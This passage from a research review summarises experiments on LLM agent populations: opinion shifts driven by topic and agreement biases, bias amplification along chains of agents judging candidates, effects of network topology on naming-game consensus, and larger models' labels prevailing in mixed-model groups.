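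The researchers assumed that four forces could move an agent's opinion. In simplified form, the expected change for agent i, which is talking to agent j, is:

α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β₁(b − xᵢ) + β₂(2 − xᵢ) + β₃(a − xᵢ)

- xᵢ and xⱼ are the two agents' current opinions, and α is the strength of interaction.
- b is the opinion that the model tends towards on this topic, and β₁ is the strength of this topic bias.
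- β₂ is the strength of agreement bias, a tendency to agree with any statement.
- a is the first speaker's opening opinion, and β₃ is the strength of anchoring, a pull towards that opinion. This term applies only to the second speaker.

All four strengths fade as the conversation goes on.

The experiment can distinguish these forces because they change opinions in different ways. If both agents hold an opinion of −2, for example, the interaction term is zero, so any systematic change must come from a bias. The researchers also repeated the conversations with negated statements. An agent with a topic bias should switch from agreeing to disagreeing when the statement becomes "Pizza is not better than sushi", whereas an agent with a strong agreement bias would agree with both versions.

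Topic bias explained the changes best for all six models, and interaction came second for most. Opinions usually converged within the first round or two, often close to the opinion the model gave when asked without an assigned position. A single agent's answer was therefore often a good first guess at where a conversation would end, unlike in many naming games.

The six models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, two versions of Mixtral, GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. In GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the most capable of the six, interaction tended to matter more than topic bias. Brockers and colleagues note that these two models also changed their opinions the least. Interaction therefore accounted for a larger share of a small total change in opinion, so the result does not show that more capable agents influence each other more.

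Agreement bias was about as strong as topic bias and interaction in Llama, close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, and negative in Qwen.

Such biases make it hard to interpret experiments that observe only groups. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss four policies for ten rounds, starting from opinions of −1, 0 or 1 on the same five-point scale. Even when no agents held fixed extreme views, the average opinion moved towards agreement by 0.66 for vaccine mandates, 0.77 for climate action and 0.78 for stricter immigration rules, but barely moved for AI safety regulation.

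This looks like a collective bias in a group that started out balanced. But the researchers had assigned the balanced opinions, so the model may have favoured these policies all along. They also did not test whether single agents move just as far when asked to reconsider their opinions ten times without a discussion. If single agents do, interaction is not the cause.

### Chains of agents with different roles

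Developers often give agents different roles, hoping that varied viewpoints will cancel out biases. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested this idea with chains of four agents. In each of 70 scenarios, such as deciding who should receive an organ transplant, the agents compared three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Each agent gave every candidate a probability of being the right choice and explained its reasons, which the next agents could read.

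The researchers measured bias with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. For three candidates, their worked examples amount to:

G = ⅔ × (highest probability − lowest probability)

Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% give a G of 0.267, and probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% give 0.4. The researchers then divided each agent's average G by that of the first agent in the chain. A result of 1.5 means an agent's probabilities were, on average, 50% more unequal than the first agent's.

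Inequality rose along the chain in all eight models tested, most of them from 2024, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also rose when the agents played a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer and a merchant. Having one agent reflect critically on the earlier answers sometimes reduced inequality, but it rose again by the end of the chain.

Combining two models did not stop the increase either. In a system where agents received answers from several others, the ratio reached 2.04 with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 with both. The mixed system was less extreme than GPT-4o-mini alone, which is compatible with Okawa's finding that mixing weakens a consensus. But it was more extreme than DeepSeek-R1 alone, so using only DeepSeek-R1 would have reduced the ratio more than mixing did.

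The measure counts any departure from an even split as bias, whichever candidate benefits. G would rise just as much if agents became more confident about a random candidate in each scenario as if they always favoured the youngest. Li and colleagues did find that the last agents in chains of DeepSeek-V3 tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. To show that the chain had created or strengthened these preferences, they would also need to report the first agents' choices in the same way.

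The wording of the task may have contributed. In the published prompts, the researchers tell agents to consider age, race and gender in their judgment. An agent that follows this instruction has to find a reason to treat the candidates differently, and later agents can build on that reason.

In one example with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agents gave balanced answers about a visa application until the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often the ones who innovate. The first agent then favoured the youngest candidate, and later agents in the chain strengthened that preference.

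### Who meets whom

In most of the naming games in earlier sections, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* studies agents that can meet only their neighbours in a network. It reuses the policies that Flint and colleagues extracted from Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which all date from 2024 or early 2025.

The simulated groups had between 1,000 and 100,000 agents and used the same eleven word pairs as before. Besides well-mixed populations, the researchers tested three kinds of network. In the sparsest, every agent had four neighbours. In another, most agents had four or five. The third had a few hubs, with up to 100 neighbours each in a group of 10,000, while about half of the agents had only four or five.

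Populations reached agreement on every network for 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. In 40 of these 42, the same word won most runs regardless of the network or group size. A bias found in a well-mixed population therefore usually predicts what will happen in a network.

The two exceptions both involved GPT-4o. One was the reversal between "she" and "he" mentioned earlier, which the table breaks down by group size.

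| Agents | Well-mixed population | Four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | "she" wins 95% | "he" wins 71% |
| 10,000 | "she" wins 100% | "he" wins 95% |
| 100,000 | "she" wins 100% | "he" wins 100% |

The other exception was the pair "tall" and "short". "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs in well-mixed populations, but "short" won at least 94.5% when every agent had four neighbours. Both reversals became more reliable as the groups grew, so chance cannot explain them.

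Fixed neighbours can change the winner because they change which memory states are common. An agent with four neighbours and a five-round memory must have met at least one of them twice in its last five rounds. Its neighbours also remember many of the same encounters. In a well-mixed group of 100,000, an agent almost never meets the same partner twice within five rounds.

Networks can also produce agreement where a well-mixed population has none. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when well-mixed, but always did when each agent had four neighbours. The researchers then reshuffled all connections before every interaction, so that each agent still had four neighbours but kept meeting different ones. Agreement disappeared completely, so it had depended on agents keeping the same neighbours.

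Agreement was still rare for "less" and "more", the other pair on which large Llama groups never agreed. Groups of 1,000 agents with four neighbours each reached agreement in only 10% of runs, and larger groups never did.

Sparse networks mainly slowed agreement for GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. QwQ-32B groups choosing between "she" and "he" took about 12 times as long to agree when agents had four neighbours as when any agent could meet any other. With 16 neighbours, no QwQ-32B group took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama was less consistent, and its groups agreed faster on sparse networks for three word pairs.

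People may respond differently to sparse networks than the simulated agents do. The researchers cite a laboratory experiment in which human players reached a shared convention when they mixed freely, but not when each had four fixed neighbours. But the simulated agents had far more time, with up to 100,000 population rounds.

### Groups of different models

All the naming-game groups described so far used copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. A typical group had eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

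The game resembled Tanaka's, with three meaningless labels and a memory of the last 20 labels heard. But each agent's memory initially contained only the label assigned to its model, instead of being empty, so the group began in complete disagreement.

The researchers ran 108 games with each of seven model families: Claude 5, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5. Many of these models are much newer than those in the other experiments, although newer versions of some have since come out. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the medium model's and then the small model's.

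The pattern held in groups with 12 agents from each of two models. The stronger model won most of the 48 games in each pairing: GPT-5 won 32 against GPT-5 mini, Opus 5 won 39 against Haiku 4.5, the largest Gemma 4 model won 32 against the smallest, and the largest Qwen 3.5 model won 40 against the medium one.

The labels cannot explain these results, because the researchers switched which model started with which label. When they combined models of similar size from three families, the models won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, and none was clearly ahead.

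Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models win because they respond more decisively to the majority in their memory. They describe this with a number w, called assertion strength. If a label makes up a share m of an agent's memory and there are only two labels, the agent says it with probability:

m + w × m(1 − m)(2m − 1)

An agent whose memory is 60% "fmhja" says "fmhja" 60% of the time when w = 0, 72% when w = 2.52, and 77% when w = 3.44. The estimated w is 2.52 for the smallest Gemma 4 model and 3.44 for the largest.

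| Family | Large model | Medium model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

An agent with a high w keeps saying its original label as long as that label has a majority in its memory, while an agent with a low w starts repeating other models' labels sooner, which helps those labels spread. Longer memories strengthened the effect in the open-weight families. The large Qwen 2.5 model beat the medium one in 56% of games with a six-label memory and in 92% with a 40-label memory.

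This explanation is plausible but provisional. The researchers estimated w from the same games it was meant to explain, so the close fit does not show that w can predict the winner of a new game. The estimates also did not separate the large and medium models in the families available only through an online service. The explanation also does not account for the 7% to 9% of games that the small model won in the three families in the table. Once other agents adopt a small model's label, a large model can promote that label as strongly as its own.

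The experiment shows that a policy measured from one model is not enough to predict how a mixed group will behave. A prediction would need the policy of every model in the group and the number of agents running each model. The experiment does not test whether neutral agents develop a bias, because each agent started with a memory full of one label.

Mixing models did not prevent agreement in this game, as all but one of the 324 games with the three families in the table ended in consensus. Okawa's mixed debates were less one-sided, but they had only three agents and lasted a few rounds, and the agents revised their choices after seeing the latest answers. The naming game ran for up to 60 population rounds, so even a modest difference in how firmly the models kept to their labels could decide the winner.
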